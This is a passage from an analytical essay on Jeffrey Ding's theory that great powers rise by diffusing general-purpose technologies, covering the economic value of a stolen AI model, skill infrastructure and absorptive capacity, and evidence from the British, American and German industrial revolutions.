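|---|---|---|
| When do most of the gains come? | Early, while the innovator has few competitors | Late, often decades after the technology appears |
| What puts a country ahead? | Innovation in new industries | Diffusion through existing and new industries |
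| Where does growth occur? | In a few industries | Across most of the economy |

This difference in timing affects which years a historian should examine. If diffusion theory is right, a country's lead in the first decade of a technology may matter little, and the productivity gap between rivals should appear later. American electrification fits the theory well, since more than 35 years passed between the first electrically driven factory machines and the productivity surge of the 1920s.

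Because the theories disagree about the source of advantage, only leading-sector theory expects the rise of a country that invents brilliantly but applies its inventions in few places. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, the political scientists Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out that a country with an early monopoly may also be the one most likely to spread the technology. The theories can be tested against each other only where one country has the early monopoly and another spreads the technology more widely, and there are few such cases.

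The breadth of growth is easier to test, at least where good industrial statistics exist. The economist Arnold Harberger compared broad growth to yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and narrow growth to mushrooms, which spring up here and there. Diffusion theory predicts broad growth. This is also the more likely pattern over long periods, because a small industry cannot grow by 20% a year for ever.

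The theories can still predict that the same country will lead, and they often concern the same inventions. Electricity, for example, is both a leading sector, made up of the firms that build generators, and a general-purpose technology used by their customers. Diffusion theory also doesn't fully explain world leadership. Wei and Solingen point out that not every country that was good at spreading technology became a dominant power, and they ask whether the form of government, or war, determines which ones do.

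### What a leak changes if use matters most

According to diffusion theory, a state that steals an AI model gets the technology early, but without any of the reorganisation that makes a technology productive. The simplified model of inventors and users helps show when this matters. Suppose a state steals a technology of quality 1 and gives it to four industries for free. If those industries can apply it at the same cost as the leader's industries, each chooses an effort of 1 and together they gain 2 units. That is more than the 1.2 units that the leader's inventor and users gain together, because the state and its industries paid nothing for the invention. If effort costs these industries ten times as much, they each choose an effort of 0.1 and together gain only 0.2 units.

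The theory therefore allows that theft can do harm, but it implies that the thief's gain depends on its ability to apply what it stole. A state without the necessary skills, institutions and computing power gains little, while the leading state's developer keeps improving its technology in response to its customers.

Comin and Mestieri's model gives an idea of the amounts. It treats every improved version of a technology as a new vintage and measures delay by the age of the best vintage that a country uses. A stolen model is a newer vintage of a technology that the thief already has in some form. Once growth has settled down, the income gap between two countries in the model is

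logarithm of income gap = g × D + I / 0.7

where g is the growth rate of income at the technological frontier, D is the difference in delay in years, and I is the difference in the logarithm of intensity. With g at 2%, a country that permanently cut its delay by one year in every technology would become about 2% richer. If it used every technology 10% more intensively, it would become about 15% richer. A year's head start in everything is worth about as much as a 1.4% rise in intensity.

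Stealing an AI model is worth much less than a year's head start in every technology. The theft covers only one version of one technology, and its benefit ends when the thief would have had something equally good anyway. If models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones, the theft saves only those months.

Stealing a model saves the cost of training it, but the thief still has to pay the larger cost of reorganisation. In the J-curve example, reorganisation cost a quarter of one year's output. In an economy of $10 trillion, even a hundredth of that amount would be $25 billion, more than a hundred times the training costs that RAND cited for the leading models of 2023, though later models have cost far more to train.

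A public leak could even favour the country that lost the model, if its firms apply the technology best. The developer would earn less, but customers at home might use AI more because prices would fall. On Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's account, though, those customers would lose too if the developer then invested less in its models.

The two theories lead to different tests. Diffusion theory predicts that after a theft, productivity across the thief's industries will rise no faster than in similar countries without the model. It also predicts little change in the victim's growth, even if the developer's profits fall sharply. In his reply to his reviewers, Ding complains that American policymakers are fixated on keeping advanced innovations from leaking to China, although the United States is well placed to win the race to spread AI.

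The weakest part of the prediction is the value of g, the growth rate at the frontier. If AI raised that rate to 10% a year, each year of delay would cost about 10% of income, and even a few months' access might matter. The prediction also assumes that human institutions set the pace of adoption. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might be an exception because it can replace workers and drive its own spread.

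### Can anyone recognise such a technology in time?

A government can act on the theory only if it knows which technologies are general-purpose. In a sharp exchange in Drezner and colleagues, Drezner accepts that historians have paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he considers the theory useful only in retrospect. Without a way to identify a general-purpose technology beforehand, the difference between the theories does not affect policy. If green technology turned out to be more widely used than AI, the institutions needed to spread it would probably differ.

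This reasoning risks being circular. A scholar who labels a technology general-purpose because it spread widely and raised productivity will naturally find that countries gained by spreading it. The label has to rest on something an observer could have known before the technology spread.

Ding answers with the work of Sergio Petralia, who uses patents to measure how general a technology is. Petralia collects patents that use vocabulary related to the technology and counts the technological classes they fall into. In an invented example, a new battery would score low if nearly all of the 1,000 patents mentioning it belonged to energy storage, while a new kind of software would score high if its 1,000 patents ranged from surgery to farming. Patents appear long before economy-wide gains in productivity, so the measure can give some warning. Ding also mentions the European Commission's attempt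 to list "key enabling technologies".

This answer rebuts the claim that identification is impossible, but it does not show that identification is reliable. Patents record inventions, while diffusion theory is about their use, and an invention can be patentable in dozens of fields but commercially useless in most of them. Inventors may also add fashionable words to their patent applications. A convincing check would apply the measure to past technologies, using only the patents available at the time, and count false alarms as well as successes. Ding says only that forecasts cannot be perfectly precise.

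Drezner's objection about time is harder to answer. If the gains take decades, a power transition begins long before anyone can see it, and the politicians responsible will have left office before they can take credit. Even an excellent foreign policy might fail because another country had spread a technology faster. Ding replies that governments do sometimes invest for the long term. His example is the training programmes for scientists and engineers in the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, provided the government carries them out in full. He adds that leaders can at least learn from research what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would enlarge the American pool of AI engineers.

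Ding has the stronger argument on one point, since the slowness of diffusion is inconvenient for politicians but is not evidence against the theory. Drezner is right, though, that the theory largely leaves out political choices. Spreading a technology creates losers as well as winners, and the winners are scattered. Ding concedes that policies for a leading sector benefit a narrower group. Such groups are usually easier to organise, which may be why governments keep choosing these policies.

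### Does AI qualify?

Drezner notes that Ding's conclusions about the United States and China depend on AI being the next general-purpose technology. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's three features are a reasonable test of whether it is.

AI keeps improving. In 2019, AI programs had trouble keeping a story consistent over a page, but four years later they were writing working software. There is also strong evidence that AI could be useful in many kinds of work, although most of it concerns potential use. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of American workers, and at least half of tasks for about 19%. They counted a task as affected if access to a model, or to software built on one, could halve the time it took without lowering quality. Human raters and an AI model judged this from descriptions of tasks, so the estimates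 show where people could use AI, but not whether they do or whether their employers have reorganised the work.

Job advertisements are closer to actual behaviour, though they show only what employers hope to do. Avi Goldfarb, Bledi Taska and Florenta Teodoridis used them in 2023 to compare machine learning, the method behind modern AI, with other emerging technologies. They checked whether employers in many industries wanted each skill, and whether employers wanted it for research as well as routine work. The research jobs are relevant to the third feature of a general-purpose technology, further invention by users. Machine learning and related data skills looked more like a general-purpose technology than the alternatives did.

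The evidence is weakest on economy-wide productivity. Drezner wrote in October 2025 that the value of spreading AI was still unclear. The history of earlier technologies makes this hard to interpret. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity with information technology in the United States and found a productivity slowdown in both periods, with a stronger slowdown in the computer age. They also found that electricity spread more broadly, while information technology seemed technologically more revolutionary. General-purpose technologies can evidently differ considerably, and weak productivity figures in the early years do not rule out a technology as one of them.

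On present evidence, AI meets the test about as well as a young technology can. Diffusion theory is therefore relevant to AI, but it doesn't establish how long the gains will take. Productivity in American manufacturing surged about 36 years after factories first used electricity to drive machinery. The same delay after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put an AI surge in 2058, much later than many AI researchers expect.

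## The skills and institutions that spread a technology

The delay between an invention and its economic gains depends partly on how many people know how to apply it. Ding therefore attributes national success largely to skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, courses, technical societies and standards that increase the number of people who can apply a general-purpose technology. This infrastructure has to help the technology's makers coordinate with many industries whose needs they barely know, and provide each industry with ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to its work.

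### Coordination and ordinary engineers

A firm that designs electric motors knows little about baking, and bakers do not know what next year's motors will be able to do. Technical societies help engineers from both industries meet, read the same journals and hear about each other's failures. Standards reduce the work of adapting motors to each industry. If five makers sell motors with different voltages and fittings to forty industries, engineers may have to work out as many as 200 combinations. With a common standard, each maker and each industry adapts once, for a total of 45 adaptations.

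Standards also make teaching easier, since a course can cover methods that most employers use. An individual employer has little reason to pay for such general training, because the worker may leave for a competitor. Public colleges and evening classes avoid this problem. Their graduates also share a technical vocabulary, which helps the maker and the user of a machine agree on what is wrong with it.

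The simplified model of inventors and users shows why skills can matter so much. Suppose better training halves the cost of applying the technology, so an effort of t costs each industry t²/4 instead of t²/2. Each of the four industries would double its effort even if the technology stayed the same. But their keener demand also leads the inventor to improve the technology, so its quality doubles from 1 to 2 and each industry's effort quadruples from 0.5 to 2. Total benefit minus costs rises eightfold, from about 1.2 to 9.3. A thief misses this feedback because the foreign developer does not hear about the problems the thief's engineers run into and earns nothing by solving them.

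Elite researchers cannot do all this work, because there are too few of them. Suppose adapting a technology to one firm takes one engineer a year. A country with 5,000 elite researchers and 20,000 ordinary engineers can serve at most 25,000 firms a year, even if the researchers give up research. A country with 500 elite researchers and 200,000 ordinary engineers can serve eight times as many. In his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, Ding (2021) therefore looks at the past supply of average mechanical engineers and argues that Germany's star chemists did not make up for a narrower base of engineers. Research still matters, because a country needs people who can teach its ordinary engineers.

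The form of skill infrastructure changes with the technology. Mechanics' institutes held night lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and universities created computer science degrees in the twentieth century. In an interview with Asia Experts Forum, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, Ding recommends community colleges and certificate programmes for AI. Another interview, published by the Swiss bank UBS, suggests judging a country's skill infrastructure by how many people can do "good-enough" AI engineering.

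### Why firms must know something before they can learn

Management research offers a related explanation for firms. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one of their examples, students who had already learned one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

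It follows that a firm's research does two jobs. It produces new knowledge, and it teaches the firm to understand what others have found. In simplified form, the model is

knowledge gained = M + γ × (θ × R + T)

where M is the firm's own research, R is its rivals' research, θ is the share of that research that leaks out, T is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university science, and γ is the firm's absorptive capacity, between 0 and 1. The important assumption is that γ rises with M.

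For example, one firm might have M = 10 and γ = 0.1, and another M = 20 and γ = 0.3. If R is 100, T is 50 and half of the rivals' research leaks out, the first firm gains 20 units of knowledge and the second gains 50. If spies then obtain everything the rivals know, θ rises to 1. The theft adds 5 units for the first firm and 15 for the second, which does more research of its own.

Cohen and Levinthal tested indirectly whether absorptive capacity matters. If it does, firms should spend more on research where outside knowledge is harder to learn, and the data on American companies broadly fit this prediction. Because the test covered firms in the late twentieth century, applying it to whole countries is an analogy, though a reasonable one.

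Many organisations rely on a few "gatekeepers", who follow outside developments and explain them to colleagues. Cohen and Levinthal point out that this works only if the colleagues know enough to understand the explanation. When a technology changes fast and nobody can tell where in the firm a new idea will be useful, they think it better to expose many employees to outside knowledge directly.

Buying the missing ability is also difficult. A firm can hire experts or consultants, but they need time to learn its routines, equipment and customers, and much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning nobody has written it down. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not notice when the field becomes important, and catching up later costs more. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout".

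### What a thief can absorb

The skill needed to use a stolen AI model depends on the task. A clerk can question a chatbot in ordinary language. This resembles an extreme case in Cohen and Levinthal's argument, where a firm needs no special expertise to absorb outside knowledge and its own research doesn't help it do so. Connecting the same model to a hospital's records takes engineers who understand both the model and the hospital. Training a better successor takes researchers who could probably have built a model similar to the stolen one themselves.

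Even tools that are easy to use seem to benefit skilled users more. Daniotti (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, reports that experienced programmers get nearly all the productivity gains from AI coding tools, which widens the gap between them and beginners. *Digital Technology Diffusion in the Age of AI*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), finds that firms that use AI tend to be more productive than other firms, but that part of the difference reflects their human and technological capital. These results support Ding's emphasis on skills, though job experience is not the same as schooling, and better tools might require less of either.

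A thief with many skilled engineers could therefore make much better use of a stolen model than one without them. Engineers who already work with open-weight models could probably use it within weeks, much as the Pascal programmers picked up LISP. The countries best able to absorb a stolen model often have good models of their own, so they gain less from it. The most worrying thief would be a country that has a large skilled workforce but whose own models are well behind.

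Secrecy takes away some of this advantage. If only a few hundred officials may know about the stolen model, the engineers in factories and hospitals who know where it would be useful cannot experiment with it. The government could release it under another name, but that would increase the risk of discovery.

A thief also cannot ask a technology's makers for help. Ding's *Research*, a summary of his publications, describes a study of how states share technology that keeps nuclear weapons safe and secure. The United States passed basic methods to the Soviet Union between 1961 and 1963. Complex methods were harder to share, because scientists had to cooperate closely and trust each other before they could pass on tacit knowledge without giving away secrets. American and Russian scientists managed this between 1994 and 2007. The United States withheld such technology from China between 1990 and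 1999 and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003. Model weights differ in that a copy works without its makers' help, but the thief still does not get the makers' tacit knowledge.

### A test across many countries

Ding built his theory on a few great powers, and his thesis tested it on three cases: Britain's rise in the First Industrial Revolution, America and Germany overtaking Britain in the second, and Japan's challenge to the United States in the third. A theory can fit so few cases by luck. His 2024 book therefore adds a statistical chapter on a wider group of countries, which examines whether skill infrastructure in software engineering correlates with computerisation, the spread of computers through a country. Drezner criticises the book on other grounds but accepts that its quantitative evidence supports the theory.

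Computers are a good choice for this test because most countries imported them, so monopoly profits from inventing them cannot explain why some countries used them more than others. The test also includes countries beyond those for which Ding devised the theory.

Even a perfect correlation between software skills and computer use would support only part of the theory, because it would not show that computer use made a country more productive than its rivals, let alone more powerful. Causation could also run the other way. A country with many computers needs programmers, so its universities offer more programming courses.

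National income could also explain the link between skills and computer use. Suppose every rich country has 40 software courses per million people and computers in 80% of its firms, while every poor country has 10 courses per million and computers in 20% of its firms. Courses and computers would be perfectly correlated even if rich countries had simply bought more of both. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing countries with similar incomes and measuring skills before computers spread, but they cannot eliminate it, because countries that invest in software courses probably also invest in electricity, telephone lines and good management. The chapter is best read as evidence that the theory's account of skills applies beyond the great powers, and as much weaker evidence that training more engineers would by itself cause a technology to spread.

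### Do good institutions mean anything more than good results?

The critics in Drezner and colleagues focus on what produces skill infrastructure. Wei and Solingen criticise Ding for identifying effective institutions by their results. They want him to say in advance which arrangements lead colleges to reform their courses, attract good teachers and work with industry.

Ding concedes that he does not specify this. He replies that the arrangements have differed in every industrial revolution but have always served to broaden and systematise engineering knowledge. The reply is fair as history, but it makes the theory harder to refute. Germany had excellent technical education in the late nineteenth century, and a sceptic may wonder whether anyone at the time could have said that it was the wrong kind. The solution is to count people with the relevant skills before the technology has spread.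 The question in the UBS interview would work, provided that somebody fixes the definition of "good-enough" beforehand.

Drezner's complaint about missing politics also applies to these institutions. Ding describes what successful countries had, but not which choices produced it or what governments gave up to get it. In reply, Ding suggests, as a subject for research, that decentralised systems of science and education may respond faster when the demand for skills changes and may favour policies that help many industries at once.

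Drezner argued in 2001 that decentralised states are better at innovation, which is the strength that leading-sector theory emphasises. If decentralisation also helps a country spread technology, the same countries will tend to do well on both theories, and it becomes harder to tell which strength made them powerful. Ding's better defence is that his theory changes what scholars need to explain. They would study how countries train ordinary engineers, instead of asking why some countries are better at training a few outstanding experts or at keeping inventions from leaking, as they would under the older theory. That is a real contribution, but it leaves the deeper cause of a country's success unexplained.

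Wei and Solingen also find that Ding says too little about the international system. A country may depend on foreign suppliers, platforms and technical standards. A leading power may also let its technology spread abroad for decades and then stop, as the United States did with China. Ding's reply to the reviewers does not address this, though he has studied part of it in a paper on how policymakers in China, India and Japan judged whether their innovation was really independent of foreigners. The omission matters a great deal for AI, because even a country with a million capable engineers cannot use a stolen model widely if foreign governments cut off its supply of chips.

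The historian Victor Seow raises the separate problem of who decides that a technology has spread. Large technical systems are often more uneven than they look from a distance, and people tend to overstate how well they work. Seow retells a story by the Russian writer Nikolai Leskov in which smiths fit tiny horseshoes to a mechanical flea, an astonishing feat that leaves the flea unable to dance. Seow argues that power also depends on maintenance and on whether practical knowledge reaches the people who need it.

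Ding groups this question with Drezner's doubts about policy and answers mainly with methods for identifying general-purpose technologies early. Those methods do not settle how to measure the use of such technologies. In a survey, 60% of firms might say they use AI because at least one employee has tried a chatbot, while AI does only 2% of the work. A government that has ordered firms to adopt AI will be tempted to publish the larger figure. Diffusion theory can still be right, but Seow's objection means that comparisons between countries should rely on how intensively people use a technology and what they produce with it.

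### Money, competition, rules and resistance

In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a research institute in Brussels, Ding said that his book was not a complete explanation of Britain's rise. It addresses the narrower question of how technology drove that rise, if it did.

His thesis considers two rival explanations. The first, external threat, is that a government that fears a foreign enemy may push through new technology despite opposition at home. The second, varieties of capitalism, is based on how firms deal with banks, workers and each other. On this view, countries where firms can easily hire, fire and raise money are better at radical change, while countries with long-term ties between firms, banks and unions are better at gradual improvement. Skills could matter under either explanation. A threatened government might found technical colleges, for example, and the threat would then have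 its effect through them.

Finance could matter just as much. In the earlier J-curve example, each unit spent on reorganisation added 0.2 units to output in every later year, a return of 20%. That makes reorganising worthwhile for a firm that can borrow at 8% but not for one that has to pay 25%, even if both have equally good engineers.

Competition gives firms a motive to adopt new technology, since a company without rivals can keep its old methods and still make money. Regulation can slow adoption or speed it up. A hospital may wait years for permission to use an AI system, but clear rules on who is liable for the system's mistakes could persuade a cautious hospital to buy one. Owners and workers who would lose from a new technology may also persuade politicians to block it, even in a country with all the engineers it needs. Wei and Solingen call such barriers "firewalls", and cite recent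 efforts by the Trump administration and Congress to hold back renewable energy.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart by looking at the labour market. If a country lags because it lacks skills, people who can apply the technology should be highly paid, and many jobs for them should be unfilled. If the obstacle is finance, regulation or weak competition, trained engineers should have trouble finding suitable work, and many will emigrate or change occupation. More courses would help mainly where skills are the obstacle.

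A government that controls the banks and the largest companies could quickly remove several obstacles to using a stolen model by supplying cheap credit, waiving regulations and overruling opponents. But it cannot create experienced engineers by decree, and managers who have to meet a target for adopting AI may install the model where its use is easiest to count rather than where it is most useful.

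## Three industrial revolutions as tests of the two theories

Ding's three historical cases are Britain's rise from 1780 to 1840, the American and German overtaking of Britain from 1870 to 1914, and Japan's failed challenge to the United States from 1960 to 2000. The evidence favours him on how widely growth was spread, but it is weaker on whether the technologies he singles out caused that growth.

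### How the test works

For each period, Ding starts from technologies that other scholars consider important and sorts them into candidate leading sectors and candidate general-purpose technologies. He then checks timing, source of advantage and breadth of growth, the three points on which the theories differ. Finally, he asks whether the winner's schools and technical societies suited the technology that mattered.

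In the British case, leading-sector theory predicts that cotton, iron or steam engines had a large effect before 1815, that exports of these goods were crucial, and that productivity grew mainly in the industries that made them. Diffusion theory predicts that machinery, steam power or the factory system had most of its effect after 1815, in a wide range of industries. Ding counts a power transition as complete when a rising country passes the leader in productivity. His definition leaves out total output, which matters in the Japanese case.

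Ding says he chose the cases to avoid favouring his own theory. In all three periods new industries were growing fast, and most scholars already attributed the outcome to them. He therefore calls the cases "most-likely" cases for leading-sector theory, meaning that if the theory works anywhere, it should work here. He rates the first two cases as unclear for diffusion theory, because steam and electricity seemed to have spread too slowly to affect which country led. He concedes that the third was likely to support his theory, since America's success with computers was already well known. The cases are therefore a demanding test of leading-sector theory but only a moderately demanding test of his own.

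Ding said in an interview with ECIPE that he began by studying these three periods for lessons about competition in AI, and that the evidence led him away from the standard account. A theory developed from three cases will usually fit them, so they cannot confirm diffusion theory as strongly as new cases would. They can still count against leading-sector theory, which is much older.

### Britain, 1780 to 1840

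Cotton is the obvious candidate for a leading sector. New spinning machines made yarn far cheaper to produce, and British cotton output grew by 2,200% between 1770 and 1815. Cotton's share of Britain's major exports rose from 1% in 1750 to almost 40% in 1801.

The timing fits less well. Ding uses output data for 26 industries that made up about 60% of British industrial production. Their trend growth rose from 2% a year to a peak of 3.8% by 1825, and most of the acceleration came after 1815. Cotton's growth had been slowing since the 1780s, while iron's rose gradually from that decade to a peak of about 5.3% a year in the 1840s.

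However, an industry's contribution to total growth can keep rising after its own growth rate peaks. An industry with 1% of output that grows by 12% a year adds 0.12 percentage points to total growth. If it later has 8% of output and grows by only 6%, it adds 0.48 points. Cotton's share of industrial production rose from 1% in 1770 to 8% in 1815, and Ding acknowledges that cotton continued to outgrow industry as a whole until 1860. The early slowdown alone therefore does not rule cotton out.

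Cotton's small share of the whole economy is a better argument against it. Between 1800 and 1860, cotton accounted for 43% of the increase in the value of exports but only 8% of the increase in national income. Exports of all kinds made up just 13% of demand for British industrial goods in 1770 and 16% in 1841. Foreign sales made some mill owners very rich, but their profits were too small to explain the rise of the whole economy.

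Iron had even less potential as a source of monopoly profits. Its share of manufacturing exports fell from 11% in the mid-1790s to 2% twenty years later, and for most of the eighteenth century Britain imported more bar iron than it made. Iron mattered because cheap supplies of it, together with better tools for cutting and boring metal, allowed British workshops to build accurate machines for many trades. These tools were still fairly crude in 1815 but improved greatly over the next two decades. Mechanical engineering's share of British patents rose from 18% in the 1780s to 34% in the 1830s.

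Two French travellers noticed the difference, writing in 1786 that ironworking was among the most essential trades and the one in which France was most deficient. France had trouble bringing good machinery into common use, but it did not lack inventions. The Jacquard loom, chlorine bleaching and the continuous paper-making machine all came from the European continent. Yet Britain was also the leading inventor. By Modelski and Thompson's count, it produced 44% of major innovations between 1811 and 1849, twice the American share. Ding rightly objects that any list of major innovations is subjective, but because Britain led in both invention and use, its case does not clearly distinguish between the two theories.

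### Was British growth broad or narrow?

Economic historians have argued for decades about how many industries took part. Ding compares Deirdre McCloskey's 1981 estimates with Nicholas Crafts's estimates from 1985.

| Source of British productivity growth, 1780–1860 | McCloskey | Crafts |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 15% | 25% |
| Iron | 2% | 3% |
| All modernised industries, including cotton and iron | 44% | 73% |
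| Agriculture | 10% | 17% |
| Everything else | 46% | 10% |

The two columns differ only in their estimate of total growth and, as a result, in how much is left for the remaining industries. Crafts kept McCloskey's figures for agriculture and the modernised industries but cut the total by about 40%. If McCloskey's total is 100 units, modernised industries supply 44 and agriculture 10, which leaves 46 for everything else. If the total is 60, only 6 units are left, or 10%. Neither scholar measured progress in the remaining industries directly, and Crafts later accepted that those industries might have improved more than his first estimates allowed.

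Peter Temin found that Britain's exports of arms, glass, carriages, hardware and other manufactures kept pace with its cotton exports through the first half of the nineteenth century. If most British industries had stagnated, they should have lost ground to foreign competitors. The finding supports the broad view, though not conclusively, because a country that needs to import more food has to export something to pay for it, and it may sell goods in which its advantage is slight.

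The table is awkward for Ding as well, because iron directly contributed at most 3% of productivity growth. His case depends on iron machinery having raised productivity in other industries. A reconstruction of the links between 17 industries in 1841 shows that metal manufacture and metal goods had the strongest combined links with the rest of the economy. Patent data also support his case. When researchers sort patents by industry, textiles lead with 15% of the total, but when they sort by technique, almost half involve mechanical technology. Machinery was clearly present in much of the economy, but the evidence does not show how much of the growth it caused. Ding himself mentions that financial reform could also have raised productivity in many industries at once.

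Steam's effects came too late, although it looks like a more natural general-purpose technology than iron machinery. Manchester, a booming industrial town, had only about 32 steam engines in 1800, a quarter-century after James Watt's design first appeared. Crafts calculated that steam added only modestly to productivity, compared with water power, its closest substitute, until at least the 1830s. Even in the 1870s, steam was hardly used in agriculture or in services other than transport.

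Ding's dividing line of 1815 is a little unfair to leading-sector theory. Thompson dates Britain's second surge, in steam and railways, to 1815–1850, so a late acceleration would fit his account. Crafts's estimates are stronger evidence against the theory. By those estimates, British industrial growth had peaked by 1825, before steam contributed much or Britain had more than a few miles of steam railway.

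### Mechanics, apprentices and institutes

In 2011 the economists Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr studied 759 British mechanics and engineers of this era. They focused on the people who adapted new machines, installed them and fixed their faults, more than on famous inventors. Most had learned through apprenticeship, with formal education playing only a minor part. Many published their work or joined public debates about technology, but many relied on secrecy or on being first to the market. So although more than 40% never took out a patent, that doesn't prove they gave their knowledge away.

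The study supports Ding on the importance of ordinary engineers, but less so on the institutions he emphasises. He credits Britain's mechanics' institutes, which numbered about 700 by 1850, and a wider network of some 1,020 associations with around 200,000 members. Many of these associations date from the 1820s or later, when industrial growth was already close to its peak, so they may have helped sustain the expansion but can hardly have started it. Apprenticeship is a better explanation because it was much older, and some researchers argue that the British system was unusually flexible.

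France had better universities than Britain. Its elite engineering school, the École Polytechnique, trained excellent engineers, but up to the mid-1830s only a third of its graduates went into private business. Oxford and Cambridge did little for British industry. Of 498 applied scientists and engineers born between 1700 and 1850, 50 had studied at one of the two and 329 had not gone to university. This fits Ding's view that a country needs a wide base of engineering skill more than a brilliant elite.

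Some historians think this comparison is too hard on France. Its middle-level technical schools, the écoles d'arts et métiers, supplied about 40% of the country's trained engineers and technicians by the 1860s, including almost all its mechanical engineers. That was a generation after the period in question, so it does not refute Ding, but it shows that France could build such a base. Peter Lundgreen, a historian of education, warns more generally against blaming a country's schools in hindsight for its economic disappointments.

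### Germany's dyes and America's machine tools, 1870 to 1914

Shortly before the First World War, German firms made over 85% of the world's dyes. They were among the first companies to employ large teams of research chemists, and their success rested on new science that competitors struggled to match. Dominance of this advanced industry was not enough to make Germany the productivity leader. *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2017) puts output per hour in German manufacturing at 60% of the American level in 1909 and 45% in 1936. British manufacturing fell from 50% of the American level in 1899 to 37% in 1938.

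Ding attributes America's advantage to machine tools and interchangeable parts. Under the older method, a skilled worker filed each part of a gun or lock until it fitted the others. Finished products therefore differed slightly, and repairs required more filing. American manufacturers increasingly used specialised machines to cut each part to the same dimensions and checked them with gauges. Assembly then took less skill and time, and a customer could replace a broken part with a new one.

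These methods spread because very different products need similar operations. Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all contain metal parts that manufacturers have to cut, drill and grind. A machine-tool maker that solved a problem for a gun factory could sell the solution to a bicycle factory. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg described this process in the 1960s, and Ding builds on his work. The process closely fits Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model.

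By Ding's figures, American industry in 1907 used more than twice as much machinery per worker as British or German industry. The United States also generated about 250 kilowatt-hours of electricity per person in 1912, roughly twice as much as Germany and more than four times as much as Britain. But electricity probably explains little of the American lead before 1914, because most factories had not yet reorganised around it.

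Skills followed a similar pattern. An 1862 law that gave the states land to fund colleges helped raise the number of American engineering schools from six that year to 126 in 1917. The schools trained engineers for general mechanical work, and professional societies promoted common standards for screws and other parts. Standards alone were not decisive, since the British engineer Joseph Whitworth had proposed a standard screw thread in 1841, more than twenty years before William Sellers proposed an American one.

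Interchangeable parts spread more slowly than admirers once thought. The historian David Hounshell showed in 1984 that Singer, the famous sewing machine maker, still depended on hand fitting in the 1880s. Diffusion theory predicts this kind of delay. The invention of the method, or a visit to a model factory, is therefore poor evidence of what most American firms were doing.

Stephen Broadberry raised a more serious objection in 1998. American factory workers already produced about twice as much as British ones around 1870, and this ratio changed little before 1914. In his account, the United States and Germany overtook Britain mainly by moving workers out of agriculture and by improving their services relative to Britain's. Machine tools may explain why American factories were already ahead, since the methods date from earlier in the century, but they are a weaker explanation of how the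 country overtook Britain. A defender of diffusion theory would have to show that better machinery also raised productivity on railways, farms and in shops, which is plausible but harder to demonstrate.

Leading-sector theorists can also dispute that their theory predicts German leadership. Thompson credits the leading sectors of this period, including chemicals, to the United States, so American leadership fits his version of the theory. The German case still counts against the simpler claim, common in debates about technology policy, that whichever country dominates the most scientific industry will lead.

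### How chemical engineering spread

American industry eventually used chemistry more widely than German industry did, even though German firms had made many of the discoveries. This was partly because of a new way of teaching. In Germany, chemists typically developed a process for a particular product and worked with mechanical engineers to build the plant. In 1915 the American consultant Arthur D. Little proposed dividing all chemical production into a small set of common steps he called unit operations, such as grinding, drying, distilling and filtering.

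An engineer who understood the general principles of distillation could apply them to petrol, alcohol or perfume. If ten industries used the same eight processes and trained people separately for each, they would need eighty kinds of specialist. A common course could teach all eight processes and prepare graduates to work in any of the ten industries. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave chemical engineering its own department in 1920, and American oil refineries became important employers of its graduates. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen summarize Ding's point that the United States gained its advantage by applying basic chemical processes on a large scale in many industries.

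German knowledge still mattered to American industry. Bakker and colleagues report that American firms obtained German chemical patents after the First World War, some because the government had expropriated them. Standard Oil of New Jersey later licensed all the oil patents of IG Farben, the German chemicals group, for $35 million, about 30% of all American industry's spending on research and development in 1930. Industrial chemicals and oil refining both relied heavily on such purchases, and the American lead in efficiency was larger in both than in manufacturing as a whole.

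This is good evidence that a country can use foreign inventions better than the country that made them, but poor evidence about the power transition Ding wants to explain, because chemical engineering became a separate discipline only after his period ends in 1914. The buyers were also highly capable already. Standard Oil had the refineries, engineers and customers it needed to use the new methods.

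### What the "great inventions" contributed

The economist Robert Gordon attributes much of American growth in the twentieth century to a few great inventions, which he groups into electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemistry, and communication and entertainment. Bakker and colleagues used data on 38 sectors to measure how much the associated industries contributed to total factor productivity.

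| United States | 1899–1909 | 1929–1941 | 1899–1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in total factor productivity, per year | about 0.9% | 1.86% | 1.3% |
| Contribution of great-invention industries, in percentage points | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Their share of the total | 29% | 45% | 38% |

These figures include wholesale and retail trade, which benefited from lorries and telephones but also from larger shops. Without wholesale and retail trade, the share for the whole period is 21%. The three largest contributors were trade, railways and farming. They were not among the most exciting industries of the time, but they were big enough for modest improvements to matter. The fastest-growing sector did not make the largest contribution in any period studied.

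This is a serious problem for the claim that a few new industries drove national growth. Even so, those industries produced 21% of productivity growth while making up only 9% of output.

The results do not clearly support diffusion theory either. Growth could be broad because one technology improved many industries, or because many industries improved for separate reasons. Bakker and colleagues tested the first explanation for electricity by checking whether productivity accelerated more in manufacturing industries that installed electric motors faster. They found this effect in the 1920s but not in the 1930s. Even with this effect included, electricity accounted for only about 14% of growth in American total factor productivity in the 1920s. They conclude that spillovers from electricity did not drive American growth.

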